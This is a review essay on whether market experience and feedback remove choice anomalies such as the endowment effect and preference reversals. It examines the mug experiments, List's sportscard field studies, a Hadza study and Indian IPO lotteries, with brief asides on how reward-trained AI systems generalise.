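# Market Experience, Expertise and Choice Anomalies: Does Feedback Make Decision-Makers Coherent?

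## Choice anomalies and the idea that experience removes them

Economists usually describe a decision-maker as someone who has a stable ranking of possible options and chooses the highest-ranked one available. A choice anomaly is a systematic departure from that description. Psychologists and economists have documented many such anomalies since the late 1960s, but they still disagree about whether these are mistakes. Some regard them as beginners' errors that people stop making once they have practiced enough and experienced the consequences of enough errors. Others think they reflect what people actually want, in which case there is no mistake for practice to correct.

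### What coherence requires

An agent is coherent if their choices, prices and beliefs are consistent, so that one stable set of preferences could explain them all, whether or not those preferences show good taste. For example, someone who prefers burnt toast to fresh bread every time, at every price, is coherent.

The most basic requirement of coherence is that a person's rankings stay consistent. DesRoches (2020) gives the usual formal version, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if Joe takes x when he could have had y, his other choices must not reveal that he prefers y to x. Whether he prefers a mug to a pen should not depend on which one he already owns. His prices should also agree with his choices, so if he would choose the mug, he should not put a higher price on the pen. An agent that breaks these rules is in principle open to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one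 by one but that together guarantee it a loss.

*Kahneman's tryst with reasonableness* (2024) quotes Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, calling this standard "impossibly restrictive" because no finite mind could follow all its rules. Nobody expects people to meet it in full, but researchers can measure how far and in which direction they depart from it, and whether experience reduces these departures.

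### Owning a thing and valuing it

The endowment effect, which the economist Richard Thaler named in 1980, is the tendency to value a good more when one owns it. It shows up as a gap between willingness to accept (WTA), the lowest price at which a person would sell a good, and willingness to pay (WTP), the highest price at which they would buy it. For a cheap good the two should be nearly equal, because owning it barely changes a person's wealth. In surveys they are often far apart. *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) cites hunters who would pay $247 on average to prevent the loss of a duck habitat but would demand $1,044 to accept it.

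Surveys are weak evidence, though. No money changes hands, and people may answer out of habit as if they were haggling, where sellers do well to start high and buyers to start low. If so, the gap is a bargaining mistake that an experienced trader would learn to avoid.

Knetsch's main experiment avoided haggling by leaving prices out. He gave 76 students at the University of Victoria a coffee mug, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then told them they could swap the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate by holding up a piece of coloured paper. A second class of 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third class of 55 started with nothing and chose between the two.

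The measure here is the trade rate, the share of people who swap the good they received for the other one. Without an endowment effect it should be about 50%, even if most people prefer the same good. Suppose that a share p of people prefer mugs, and that an experimenter hands out mugs and chocolate at random, half and half. Chance then spreads the mug-lovers evenly over the two groups. Among those holding mugs, the 1 − p who would rather have chocolate swap. Among those holding chocolate, the p who would rather have a mug swap. The overall trade rate is

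½ × (1 − p) + ½ × p = ½

whatever p happens to be. If nine people in ten prefer mugs, only 10% of the mug holders trade but 90% of the chocolate holders do. The experimenter can therefore test for an effect of ownership without knowing what anybody likes.

In Knetsch's third class, where students chose freely, 56% took the mug, so tastes were fairly evenly split. Yet 89% of the students who started with a mug kept it, as did 90% of those who started with chocolate. If the 163 owners had shared the third class's tastes, about 82 would have swapped, but only about 17 did. Knetsch assigned the goods by class rather than by student, so the comparison assumes that the classes had similar tastes. But no plausible difference between classes at one university would move the share preferring mugs from 10% to 89%.

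Haagsma and v. Mouche (2016) raise a better objection in *On the Endowment Effect in 'Apple-Mars' Experiments*. They point out that people who do not care which good they have will probably keep the one they hold, if only to save the bother of trading. If a share n of the sample is indifferent, the expected trade rate falls from one half to (1 − n)/2. They apply this to a Dutch experiment with apples and Mars bars in which 34% of 554 people traded. Ordinary preferences could produce that figure if 32% of the people were indifferent, and the experiment did not check whether they were. For the same formula to explain Knetsch's data, nearly four students in five would have to be indifferent between a mug and a bar of chocolate, which is hard to believe. Indifference also would not explain the result of his second test, in which students who began with chocolate bars valued them at about $1.83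 on average, while students who began with dollar bills valued the bars at about $0.90.

People in these experiments trade too little. Some researchers call this pattern an "exchange asymmetry" to avoid assuming a cause. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, use the term because they reject the standard explanation, loss aversion. Under loss aversion, people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so giving up a mug would hurt more than getting one would please.

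### The mug markets

A single offer to swap gives people no chance to learn, so Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) ran a market for the goods several times in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*.

Their first experiment began with tokens. Each of 44 Cornell students had a slip stating what the experimenters would pay them for a token, so owning one should not have changed its value to them. Token trading matched theory almost exactly, with 12, 11 and 10 sales in three rounds where the experimenters expected 11. Then every second student received a mug that sold for $6 in the university bookstore, and the class held four mug markets under the same rules. The experimenters announced the price and number of sales after each round, and at the end they drew one round at random to be binding. About 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands each time, but actual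 sales were a fifth of that. The median seller wanted more than twice what the median buyer would pay. Pen sales were somewhat closer to expectations, at 41% of the predicted number.

The token sales make the result persuasive because confusion about the rules, a habit of haggling or the nuisance of trading would have reduced them too. Over the first four experiments, token sales reached 91% of the expected number, while sales of goods reached only 31%. In another version, the experimenters drew the price at random so that no student could influence it, and only 6 of the expected 14.5 sales took place. A further version added "choosers", who owned no mug and said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers both went home with either a mug or money, but the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the median buyer's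 $2.87. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from owners' reluctance to give up their mugs.

Repeating the markets did little to bring sales up to the expected level. In the longest series, five mug markets with about 74 students, sales were 6, 4, 4, 8 and 8, when about 18 were expected each time. Sales of cheap folding binoculars were 4, 4, 3 and 3, against an expected 9.5. Earlier researchers had reported that market experience shrinks the gap between selling and buying prices, but Kahneman and his co-authors replied that those studies compared hypothetical answers with later, binding ones. In one of the studies, on the value of trees in a park, the ratio of selling to buying prices fell from 77 in a survey to 6.1 in the first laboratory auction that might be binding, and then only to 5.6 in the last. Nearly all of the fall came with the move from the survey to the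 auction, rather than with practice in the auction.

They concluded that the gap is not the kind of mistake that "experience, training, or 'market discipline'" would remove. That goes further than the data, because four or five rounds in one classroom provide very little experience, and the feedback was mild. A student who asked too much for her mug took it home with no sign that she had done badly. People who trade for years may behave differently, and the economist John List later studied them in field experiments at sportscard markets.

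Kahneman and colleagues also expected no endowment effect for goods that people hold only to resell, since a dealer sees stock much as the students saw tokens. A dealer who swaps freely at the stall is therefore no counterexample to their view, because the same dealer might still ask twice as much for a mug at home as they would pay for it.

### Preference reversals

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the gamble they rejected. In the usual pattern, people choose the gamble with a likely small prize but put a higher price on the one with an unlikely large prize.

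Kim and Hoffman (2018), in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, offered students two bets worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. The safe bet had a 35 in 36 chance of paying $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot had an 11 in 36 chance of paying $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. In the control group, 20 students chose the safe bet, and 9 of them then named a higher selling price for the long shot. Of the 14 who chose the long shot, only 2 named a higher price for the safe bet. This asymmetry makes preference reversal an anomaly rather than noise, because carelessness alone should produce both kinds of error about equally often.

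Preference reversals and endowment effects violate different requirements of coherence. In a preference reversal, a person chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other, while in an endowment effect, the value a person places on a good depends on whether they own it. Something that removes one anomaly may therefore not remove the other.

### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott named the view that experience removes choice anomalies the "discovered preference hypothesis" in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). On this view, people have coherent preferences all along but do not at first know how to act on them. They learn what they want "through a process of reflection and practice", as Plott puts it in a passage quoted by Tufano (2008) in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*. According to the hypothesis, as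 Sugden (2024) describes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, many biases affect a person's behaviour in an unfamiliar task, but with strong enough incentives and enough practice, the person arrives at considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences.

If Plott is right, the mug experiments tested people before they had enough experience. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) discusses what this would mean for economics. Anomalies would be errors in the preferences people state, and would not refute standard theory.

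Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, think the most credible way a market could teach people is by leading them to correct errors that have cost them something. Suppose a buyer values a mug at $3 but bids $5. If the market price is $4, she buys at a loss of $1 and bids less next time. If the price is $6, she buys nothing, loses nothing and has no reason to change her bid, though it is still too high. So even if this mechanism works, a market corrects only the mistakes that lead to a bad purchase or a missed bargain. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, describe the evidence that people converge on stable preferences as mixed, although they list several experiments in which choices moved towards the rational benchmark with practice.

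Sugden recounts Kahneman's 1996 reply to Plott, which objected to Plott's method. Plott keeps the rational model wherever it fits and, where it does not, assumes that the rationality is there but latent. Kahneman compared this with a science of eyesight that studied only illusions and took accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and understanding accurate sight also requires knowing about such cues. An experienced trader's coherent choices likewise need explaining, and they may come from a habit that suits trading rather than from hidden preferences that experience has revealed.

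Kahneman had not always held this view. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses from a reference point, he and Amos Tversky wrote that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. Sugden suspects that this concession was tactical. In 2015 Kahneman wrote to him that incoherence is "a fact of life". His example was a choice between two public health programmes, where people prefer one when the question counts lives saved and the other when it counts lives lost. He said that people are dumbfounded when shown their two answers, and that neither seems to them the true one. On Plott's account, there should be a true answer for them to discover. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, connect this to Kahneman's broader view that people act mostly on intuition, guided by whatever they happen to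 see at the moment.

*Constructing Stable Preferences* takes an intermediate position, that experienced consumers have consolidated their preferences, which need not have been fully formed beforehand. In a related account, called shaping, people adjust their stated values toward the prices they see in a market, whatever their own preferences. On either account, experience can make behaviour look more orderly without people discovering preferences they already had.

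Consistent behaviour among traders does not settle the argument alone, because discovery, construction and shaping can all produce it in the market where the trader has practised. The same people's behaviour in other settings is better evidence, although even Plott's hypothesis does not imply that what people learn about one kind of choice will carry over to every other. Someone could learn how much they value mugs and still be inexperienced with lotteries.

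If feedback produces coherence, does it make agents coherent in general, or only in the tasks they have practised? The same question arises for AI systems trained by reward, because developers can reward only some of the choices these systems will eventually make. If coherence does not extend beyond the practised tasks, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of whether their other choices will follow one stable set of preferences.

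## Field experiments on traders and the endowment effect

John List's field experiments are the best-known evidence that market experience, meaning practice in buying, selling and swapping with real consequences, can remove the endowment effect. The students in the mug markets had only four or five rounds of practice, whereas List tested people who had been trading for years. He had once dealt in sportscards and remembered being wary of swaps at first, when more experienced dealers made them readily.

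### Swaps at a sportscard show

*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) reports an experiment with 148 people at a sportscard show, half of them dealers and half ordinary visitors. Each person received a piece of sports memorabilia for filling in a five-minute survey, which asked among other things how many trades they made in a typical month. Some got a ticket stub from the 1996 baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played, and others got a certificate commemorating the pitcher Nolan Ryan's 300th win. Few people at the show would have traded either item before. After the survey, List brought out the other item, let the person look at both and offered a swap.

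The starting items were assigned at random, so about half the people should have swapped, whatever their tastes. About 45% of dealers did. Among visitors who traded often, 46.7% swapped (14 of 30), but only 6.8% of the less experienced visitors did (3 of 44), which is even lower than the roughly 10% in Knetsch's classes. List repeated the test among people who collect and trade decorative pins at Walt Disney World's Epcot Center, and the trade rate again moved towards one half as experience increased.

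A swap shows whether someone is reluctant to trade but does not measure that reluctance in money, so List also ran an auction. Non-dealers' willingness to accept (WTA) was 5.6 times their willingness to pay (WTP), while the ratio for dealers was 1.3.

There is strong evidence that experienced and inexperienced visitors behaved differently. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 14 of 30 against 3 of 44 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples. The evidence for the stronger claim, that the effect disappears among experienced traders, is much weaker. List could not reject a trade rate of 50% for them, but 14 out of 30 is compatible with any true rate from about 29% to 65%. If the true rate were 35%, which would be a sizeable anomaly, a test on 30 people would fail to detect it about two times in three. The dealers' ratio of 1.3 is also compatible with some effect,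 since it means they asked 30% more than they offered.

Indifference may also explain part of the contrast. Haagsma and v. Mouche's formula implies that a trade rate of 6.8% would require 86% of the inexperienced visitors to have no preference between the two items. Such a high share was hard to believe for mugs and chocolate, but it is easier to believe for casual visitors choosing between two pieces of memorabilia they knew little about. Frequent traders probably had firmer opinions, so experience may have given them a preference to act on, whether or not it also weakened their attachment to what they held. Indifference does not explain the auction results, but uncertainty might, because someone unsure what a thing is worth has reason to ask high and bid low.

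Dealers might also have treated the ticket stub as stock, for which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler expected no endowment effect. *Substitutability, Experience, and the Value Disparity* (List, 2002) addressed this using more than 350 decisions about the Ripken stubs. More than 90% of the participants said they planned to keep the stub for their own collection, and excluding the rest changed the results little. List elicited prices through an auction in which chance determines how many of the highest bidders buy, and by comparing each person's stated value with a randomly drawn price. Both methods are designed so that people do best by stating their true values. Under both, the gap between WTA and WTP was much smaller for experienced people.

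### Selection and treatment

None of these comparisons can show whether trading changes people. Someone who hates parting with things will probably not last long as a dealer, so the people still trading after several years may never have had the endowment effect. This is the selection explanation, and the alternative, that trading makes people more coherent, is the treatment explanation. If selection accounts for all of List's results, they show who goes into sportscard trading but not what feedback does.

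List first responded by retesting 53 people about a year later. He compared each person with their own earlier behaviour to control for fixed traits, such as a lifelong lack of attachment to possessions. He found that people who had become more active traders in the meantime had also become more willing to swap.

This is better evidence than a comparison of dealers with visitors, but List did not control who traded more during that year. A collector who was running out of space, for example, might become less attached to his things. He would then trade more at shows and also be more likely to accept List's swap, even if the extra trading had no effect on that choice. People who had lost interest in the hobby were probably also harder to find again.

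In another experiment, List had participants practice trading in a classroom over four weeks. Their endowment effect shrank but did not disappear. Because List provided the practice himself, the result supports some effect of practice on the bias. It also suggests that a month of classroom trading reduces the bias much less than the difference between novices and dealers would imply.

### Giving novices experience

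In a second paper, *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, List (2011) conceded that his earlier work had relied on modelling assumptions to separate the effect of market experience from selection. He therefore ran a new experiment at a sportscard show near Chicago, in which he assigned the experience himself. He chose 60 visitors who made no trades in a typical month and who signed a promise to return for later experiments. In September 2007, all 60 went through the usual procedure of a gift, a survey and an offer to swap.

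Half of the novices then received a package of cards and memorabilia worth about $25. List had asked dealers beforehand which items would interest them, so that the novices would find willing trading partners. An assistant told these novices that they could sell, swap or keep the items. They also earned a ticket in a lottery for $500 for every trade they made. The control group received no package and no tickets for trading. List repeated the swap experiment with new goods in December and February, and gave the first group another package in December.

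| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given trading experience | 10.0% (3 of 30) | 34.5% (10 of 29) | 55.2% (16 of 29) |
| Control group | 13.3% (4 of 30) | 10.7% (3 of 28) | 20.7% (6 of 29) |

The groups started out almost equal, and by February they were 34.5 percentage points apart. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but with 29 people in each group the true effect could be from about 11 to 58 points. Only two people left the study altogether, and the result holds even if List assumes that the missing people behaved in whatever way would hurt his hypothesis most, so dropouts do not explain the difference.

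List switched between the two treatments at the top of every hour instead of randomizing each visitor separately. People who arrive at a show in the same hour may have come together or resemble each other in other ways. If so, 60 visitors assigned this way provide less information than 60 assigned individually.

In the experienced group, 16 of 29 people (55.2%) swapped. List remarks that this group ended up trading too much, since the rate is above one half, but if the true rate were exactly 50%, chance would produce 16 or more swaps over a third of the time.

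A bigger problem is that a trade rate near 50% does not guarantee that anyone is coherent. If half the novices had learned to always swap their starting item while the other half still always kept theirs, the trade rate would be 50%, but the starting item would determine what every one of them took home. The trade rate is good at detecting a general reluctance to trade, but it cannot distinguish this mixture from people who follow their preferences.

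This matters because List had rewarded people for swapping. He himself suggested that the novices, after six months of incentives to trade, may have thought they should trade in the experiment too. This would be an experimenter-demand effect, in which subjects do what they think the researcher expects. The lottery made such expectations easy to guess, because any trade earned a ticket, even a bad one. The control group does not help rule this out, since it received neither the experience nor the tickets. A group given tickets for something unrelated to trading, such as visiting dealers' tables, would have been a better comparison. All 29 people who stayed earned at least one ticket, but List does not report how many trades they made, so it is unclear how much practice they got.

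The sportscard auction results are harder to explain as an attempt to please the researcher. Experienced people asked about $17 less than inexperienced people and offered only $2 to $4 more, though nobody had been paying them to lower their selling prices. But those traders had chosen their own level of experience, so selection could explain the difference. The case for a treatment effect is therefore strongest when the experiments are considered together, and it would be stronger still if one large study had avoided both weaknesses.

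List also says that other researchers had broadly replicated his findings by 2010, and he cites nine papers. Several are about other topics, such as price bubbles, framing effects among experimental economists, and the disposition effect (investors' habit of selling winning shares too early and keeping losing ones too long). These may support the general idea that experience reduces anomalies, but they do not repeat the sportscard experiment. Engelmann and Hollard come closer in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (2010), which uses a laboratory experiment with forced trading to examine whether the obstacle to trading is trade uncertainty, or doubt about the act of trading itself. List ran a further test in 2004 with mugs and chocolate, and again found that experienced traders behaved much as standard theory predicts.

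### Hunter-gatherers with and without markets

In *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014) studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers who live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania, and found that people with hardly any market experience showed the endowment effect least strongly. We would expect the opposite if people started with the effect and market experience removed it.

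The Hadza live in camps of about 30 people, own little more than they can carry and share almost all their food. Someone who has two knives can expect others to ask for one. Most camps are hard to reach, but those near the village of Mangola are close to the safari parks. By 2010, between 10 and 20 carloads of tourists were visiting them each week in the high season. Hadza in that area make extra bows and arrows to sell to tourists, and buy food and alcohol in the village.

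The researchers tested 91 adults, 46 from the camps near Mangola and 45 from isolated camps. Each person made one choice between two packages of biscuits and another between two lighters. Apicella ran the sessions privately in Swahili on her last day in each camp, when she normally gave people presents such as knives and pots (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013, *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*).

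People in the isolated camps swapped 53% of the time, which is not statistically different from half, while people near Mangola swapped only 25% of the time. To check whether the procedure was responsible, the researchers used two versions. They gave some people the item to hold before offering the swap. For others, they tossed a coin in plain view to assign an item and left both items on the ground until the person had decided. The second procedure addresses Plott and Zeiler's objections that people may read something into being given a particular item, or may keep it because it is already in their hands. The difference between the regions remained under both procedures, but with the coin toss it was smaller (21 points) and only marginally significant.

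Selection could also explain this result if people who were attached to their possessions moved towards the tourists, but there is little sign of enough migration. Nearly all such people would have had to move to turn an even split into a 25% trade rate. In an earlier survey of Hadza friendships and family ties, only 3.8% of the ties among people in the three Mangola camps and two camps on the western shore crossed between the two groups. The trade rate also did not depend on a camp's distance from the village once the researchers controlled for region. If people had sorted themselves by moving, we would expect fewer of those attached to their possessions to have left the most distant camps.

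Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that market transactions caused the endowment effect. The people near Mangola had also met new goods, new ideas about ownership and many Westerners, and any of these could have mattered. The sample is also less informative than 182 decisions suggest, because the comparison is between two groups of camps, eight camps in all, and anything else that differed between the regions could produce the same pattern. The trade rate has the same limitation as in Chicago, since people who chose at random between two kinds of biscuits would also swap about half the time.

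Even so, the study makes it hard to treat the endowment effect as a universal starting point that markets correct. But it does not contradict List's claim about traders, because living near a market differs from practising trade. List counted trades per month, while Apicella and her colleagues recorded where people lived, and a person in a Mangola camp might have sold many bows or none. Even the Hadza who sold regularly were mostly exchanging their own handmade goods for money, which gives little practice in comparing two similar goods and deciding whether to swap. A little contact with markets may teach people to think of things as theirs, while a great deal of trading may teach them to part with those things more readily. The two studies together fit this pattern, but nobody has followed one population through both stages.

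### Share lotteries in India

The Indian stock market provides a test with a much larger sample of people who do trade. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, studied initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Indian rules reserve part of each offering for small investors and forbid giving any successful applicant fewer shares than a minimum set by the company. If demand is so high that dividing the shares proportionally would give people less than this minimum, a lottery decides who gets any shares.

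In 2007, for example, small investors applied for almost 38 times as many shares in Barak Valley Cements as were available to them. The minimum was 150 shares. People who asked for 150 had a 2.7% chance of getting them, and people who asked for 2,250 had a 40.6% chance of getting the same 150. Winners paid 42 rupees a share, and losers got their money back. When the shares began trading, at 62 rupees, both groups could buy or sell them freely.

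Winners were far more likely than losers to own the shares, even though winners and losers who had applied for the same number differed only by luck and should soon have been about equally likely to own them. Across 54 offerings and 1.56 million accounts, 62.4% of winners held the shares at the end of the month in which trading began, compared with 1% of losers. After six months the figures were 46.6% and 1.6%, and a gap of about 35 points remained after two years.

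These investors held a financial asset, which most people buy to make money. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's reasoning about goods for resale implies that the endowment effect should have been weak or absent. List's reasoning implies that at least the experienced investors should not have shown it.

A simpler explanation is that trading takes effort. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth *v*, its price is *p*, and making a trade costs *c* in fees, time and bother. A winner sells only if *p* − *c* is greater than *v*, and a loser buys only if *v* is greater than *p* + *c*. Anyone for whom

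*p* − *c* < *v* < *p* + *c*

will keep the shares after winning but not buy them after losing, without any endowment effect. Fees and taxes were tiny, at less than a quarter of one percent of the trade, but attention and inertia could make *c* much larger. The explanation implies that people who trade all the time, and so must have low costs, should show little or no gap.

Frequent traders still showed a large endowment effect. Among 54,678 accounts that had averaged more than 20 trades a month over the previous six months, winners were 61.7 percentage points more likely than losers to hold the shares at the end of the first day, compared with 69.3 points in the full sample. After the first full month of trading, the gap was 42.7 points, compared with 52.7. The gap narrowed as trading rose to about five trades a month but changed little beyond that. Even investors with more than 30 trades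 a month were about 30 points more likely to hold the shares if they had won them. People this active are unlikely to feel much trade uncertainty. The gap also remained large among 21,113 investors who sold shares from another recent offering in the same month, so they clearly knew how to sell such shares and were paying some attention.

The result that effort has the most difficulty explaining is that winners were also more likely than losers to buy shares of the same company. In the first month, 1.66% of winners bought more, while 1.10% of losers bought any. Among frequent traders, 9.4% of winners and 6.7% of losers did so. Buying takes the same effort for both groups, so winning must have changed how attractive the shares seemed. Anagol and colleagues suggest that owning something may draw attention to its good points.

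Resentment at paying more than the winners had paid doesn't seem to explain why so few losers owned the shares. About two months after trading began, the shares had on average fallen back to roughly the original price, and still only about 1.5% of losers owned them.

List asked people at a sportscard table directly whether they wanted to trade, but nobody asked the Indian investors, who may have kept their shares simply because they never considered selling. The data also do not show how far apart WTA and WTP were. If many investors valued the shares at about the market price, a small effect of ownership could produce a large gap in holding rates between those who received shares and those who did not. The study is strong evidence that what people happen to receive still affects what they hold, even when they trade frequently, but it does not establish that the difference between WTA and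 WTP was large.

Experience with IPOs was associated with a much larger reduction in the endowment effect than general trading experience was. Among investors who had received shares in more than 30 earlier offerings, winners at the end of the first month held on average 27% of the number of shares they had been allotted, and losers held the equivalent of 7%. The gap was 20 percentage points, compared with about 60 in the full sample. Anagol and colleagues take this as support for List's finding that more experienced traders show a smaller endowment effect, although, unlike List, they still find a substantial effect among the most experienced.

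But these investors had chosen to keep applying for IPOs, so selection is again a possibility. Luck may also affect who becomes an active trader. Using the same lotteries, Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2020) found in *Learning from Noise* that winners whose new shares rose in value later traded other shares more, while those whose new shares fell traded them less. They think investors mistook chance for evidence about their own ability. If so, a long trading record partly reflects early luck and is an imperfect measure of how much someone has learned.

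The lotteries also help separate selection from treatment, because winning one gives an investor a bit of extra IPO experience at random. Recent winners showed only a slightly smaller gap in later lotteries, while the experience that Indian investors had sought out was associated with a gap 40 points smaller. This is what one would expect if much of the difference between novices and veterans came from selection. However, a single win is a much weaker treatment than List's six months of gifts and rewarded trades, so this result and List's can both be right.

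## What experienced traders learn

If trading does weaken the endowment effect, it must change something about the trader, and researchers disagree about what. The table lists five candidates, which lead to different predictions about how far the benefits of practice should extend to goods the trader has never dealt in.

| What experience may change | What to expect with unfamiliar goods |
|---|---|
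| Traders know their own tastes better | No improvement, unless the goods resemble ones they know |
| Traders feel less trade uncertainty | Improvement wherever swapping and selling work in a familiar way |
| Traders know prices better | Improvement only if they know what the new good sells for |
| Traders feel less distress at selling | Improvement with any good, if they have got used to parting with things in general |
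| Traders expect to trade goods on | Improvement with goods they expect to pass on, but not with goods they mean to keep |

### Clearer tastes

List has suggested that experienced people trade more because they are surer of what they like, or of what the goods are worth. This is the discovered preference hypothesis applied to a real market. But it isn't obvious why people who are unsure of their tastes should keep what they have rather than choose at random. In *Consumption experience, choice experience and the endowment effect*, Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer (2017) offer an explanation based on a model by Loomes, Orr and Sugden.

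Suppose someone holds a bottle of lemonade, can swap it for a packet of crisps, and has tried neither brand. She thinks she is equally likely to prefer either one, and by the same amount, which we can call 1. If she swaps, she gains 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time. If she is loss-averse, a loss counts λ times as much as a gain, with λ greater than 1, and the swap is worth

½ × 1 − ½ × λ

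to her, which is less than zero. She would also refuse to swap if she had started with the crisps. Once she has tasted both, she knows which she prefers and will take it whichever one she holds.

Humphrey and his co-authors tested whether experience reduces the endowment effect in 210 people at the University of Nottingham, using premium crisps and lemonade that few of them were likely to have tried. Each person received either two packets of crisps and one lemonade or the reverse, and could swap that bundle for the other. Of those who had tasted nothing, 42% swapped, compared with 46% of those who had tasted both products first. The first group showed no clear endowment effect, so tasting had little to reduce. Two other groups received their bundle in two steps. Of those who had chosen the first item themselves, 35% swapped, compared with 23% of those who had been given it at random. This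 suggests that practice in choosing between two goods may help a little, but a difference that large would arise about one time in ten even if choosing had no effect.

In List's 2004 test, experienced sportscard traders were more willing than other people to swap mugs and chocolate. This is also hard to explain by clearer tastes, because years of dealing in cards should not teach anyone whether they prefer a mug or a chocolate bar.

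### Free and forced trading

Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, raise this objection and propose that traders overcome trade uncertainty instead. People may overestimate the risk or cost of a deal, worry about whether it is fair, or fear offending the person who gave them the item they would trade away. Someone can have these doubts even when she knows exactly which of two goods she prefers. Everyday shopping does little to remove these doubts, because most people buy often but rarely sell.

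Engelmann and Hollard ran an experiment in Martinique with 74 people, mostly economics students, to separate trade uncertainty from uncertain tastes. It began with three rounds of trading. In each round, participants drew cards to decide which of two goods they received: coffee or rice in the first round, crisps or cola in the second, and a notepad or a pen in the third. They then had five minutes to walk around, bargain and swap.

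In the free-trade sessions, students kept whatever they held at the end of the round. In the forced-trade sessions, they could keep a good only if it was not the kind they had started with, so a student who began with coffee and still had coffee after five minutes had to hand it back. In the second and third rounds, the experimenters also gave out more of one good than the other, so that some students could not find a partner and the rest had reason to hurry.

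After the third round, every student received another good for filling in a survey, a rewritable DVD in some sessions and a pack of copy paper in others. Each student then went alone into another room, where an experimenter offered to exchange the DVD for paper or the paper for a DVD, and this time the student could decline.

After free trading, 5 of the 20 students with paper and 7 of the 18 with a DVD swapped, an average trade rate of 31.9%. After forced trading, 11 of the 20 with paper and 6 of the 16 with a DVD swapped, an average of 46.3%. Both groups had handled the same goods in the earlier rounds, none of them DVDs or paper, so the forced traders had no better chance to learn which of the two they preferred. If uncertain tastes were the only cause of the endowment effect, the two groups should have traded at similar rates.

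Voluntary practice did not seem to help. In the free-trade sessions, 3 of the 10 students who had never traded in the first three rounds swapped in the final test, as did 3 of the 10 who had traded two or three times.

Engelmann and Hollard conclude that people learn poorly in a free market. Suppose someone would gain *g* from a trade but imagines that the act of trading will also bring a loss *c*, when the real loss is almost zero. She trades only if *g* is greater than *c*. She could learn that *c* is imaginary from trades where *g* is small, but she avoids those. When *g* is large she does trade, but she may be thinking about the good she wants and not notice how easy the exchange was. She also learns nothing from refusing a trade, since she goes home with what she already had. Designers of reinforcement learning systems face a similar difficulty, called the exploration problem.

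This would explain why List's traders needed so much experience. In his 2003 study, the people without a detectable endowment effect made six or more trades a month, and had typically done so for years. It would also explain why his novices changed within six months, because the lottery tickets rewarded them for making trades they would otherwise have avoided.

The argument is stronger than the evidence for it. The free traders' reluctance is statistically significant and the forced traders' is not, but that does not establish a difference between the two groups. With so few students, a 14-point difference in trade rates would arise by chance about one time in five. Engelmann and Hollard report stronger evidence of a difference (p = 0.054), but the coefficient behind that figure matches a comparison of only the students who started with paper, where the contrast was largest.

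The students in the forced sessions may also have learned that these experimenters liked to see people trade. Engelmann and Hollard accept this possibility, but reply that a wish to please the experimenter is itself a concern about trading and has nothing to do with the goods. That is true, but this explanation makes the result less relevant to markets, because knowing what two researchers want doesn't help anyone trade at a sportscard show. The final test used new goods, but it took place minutes later, in the same building and with the same kind of swap, so it shows at most that the lesson carries over to other goods in a familiar setting.

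Trade uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation in any case, since the endowment effect remained large among frequent traders in the Indian share lotteries.

### The dispute over misunderstanding

Some economists doubt that traders ever had a bias to unlearn. *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect"* (Plott and Zeiler, 2005) attributes the gap between selling and buying prices to people misunderstanding how the experiment works.

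Experimenters often measure WTA and WTP by asking people to name a price and then drawing another price at random. Any trade takes place at the drawn price. A seller sells if that price is at least as high as the one she named, and a buyer buys if it is no higher than the one he named. Bluffing cannot help under these rules. If a seller asks $5 for a mug she values at $3, and the draw is $4, she keeps the mug when she could have had $4. But people may not realize this and may haggle out of habit.

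Plott and Zeiler therefore trained their subjects, partly through paid practice in pricing 14 lotteries. Four of the lotteries paid a small sum for certain, so subjects could easily check whether their prices made sense. After the training, there was no gap between WTA and WTP for mugs.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's unpublished lottery data showed a significant and persistent gap, although the subjects and the method of naming prices were the same as for the mugs. Isoni et al. ran new experiments and confirmed both results, finding a gap for lotteries but none for mugs. If training removes the gap by removing confusion about the procedure, it is hard to see why it should work for only one kind of good.

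Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that the lottery rounds were training, so they show how people behave before they understand the task. Many subjects had named prices that made no sense under any theory, and buyers and sellers seemed to hold different beliefs about how the random draws would turn out. They also said they had never claimed to remove every gap, though they conceded that their abstract could mislead someone who read only the abstract. This is a fair defence of what they wrote about mugs. But subjects had much more experience by the end of the practice than at the start, so if confusion caused the gap for lotteries, we would expect it to have shrunk along the way.

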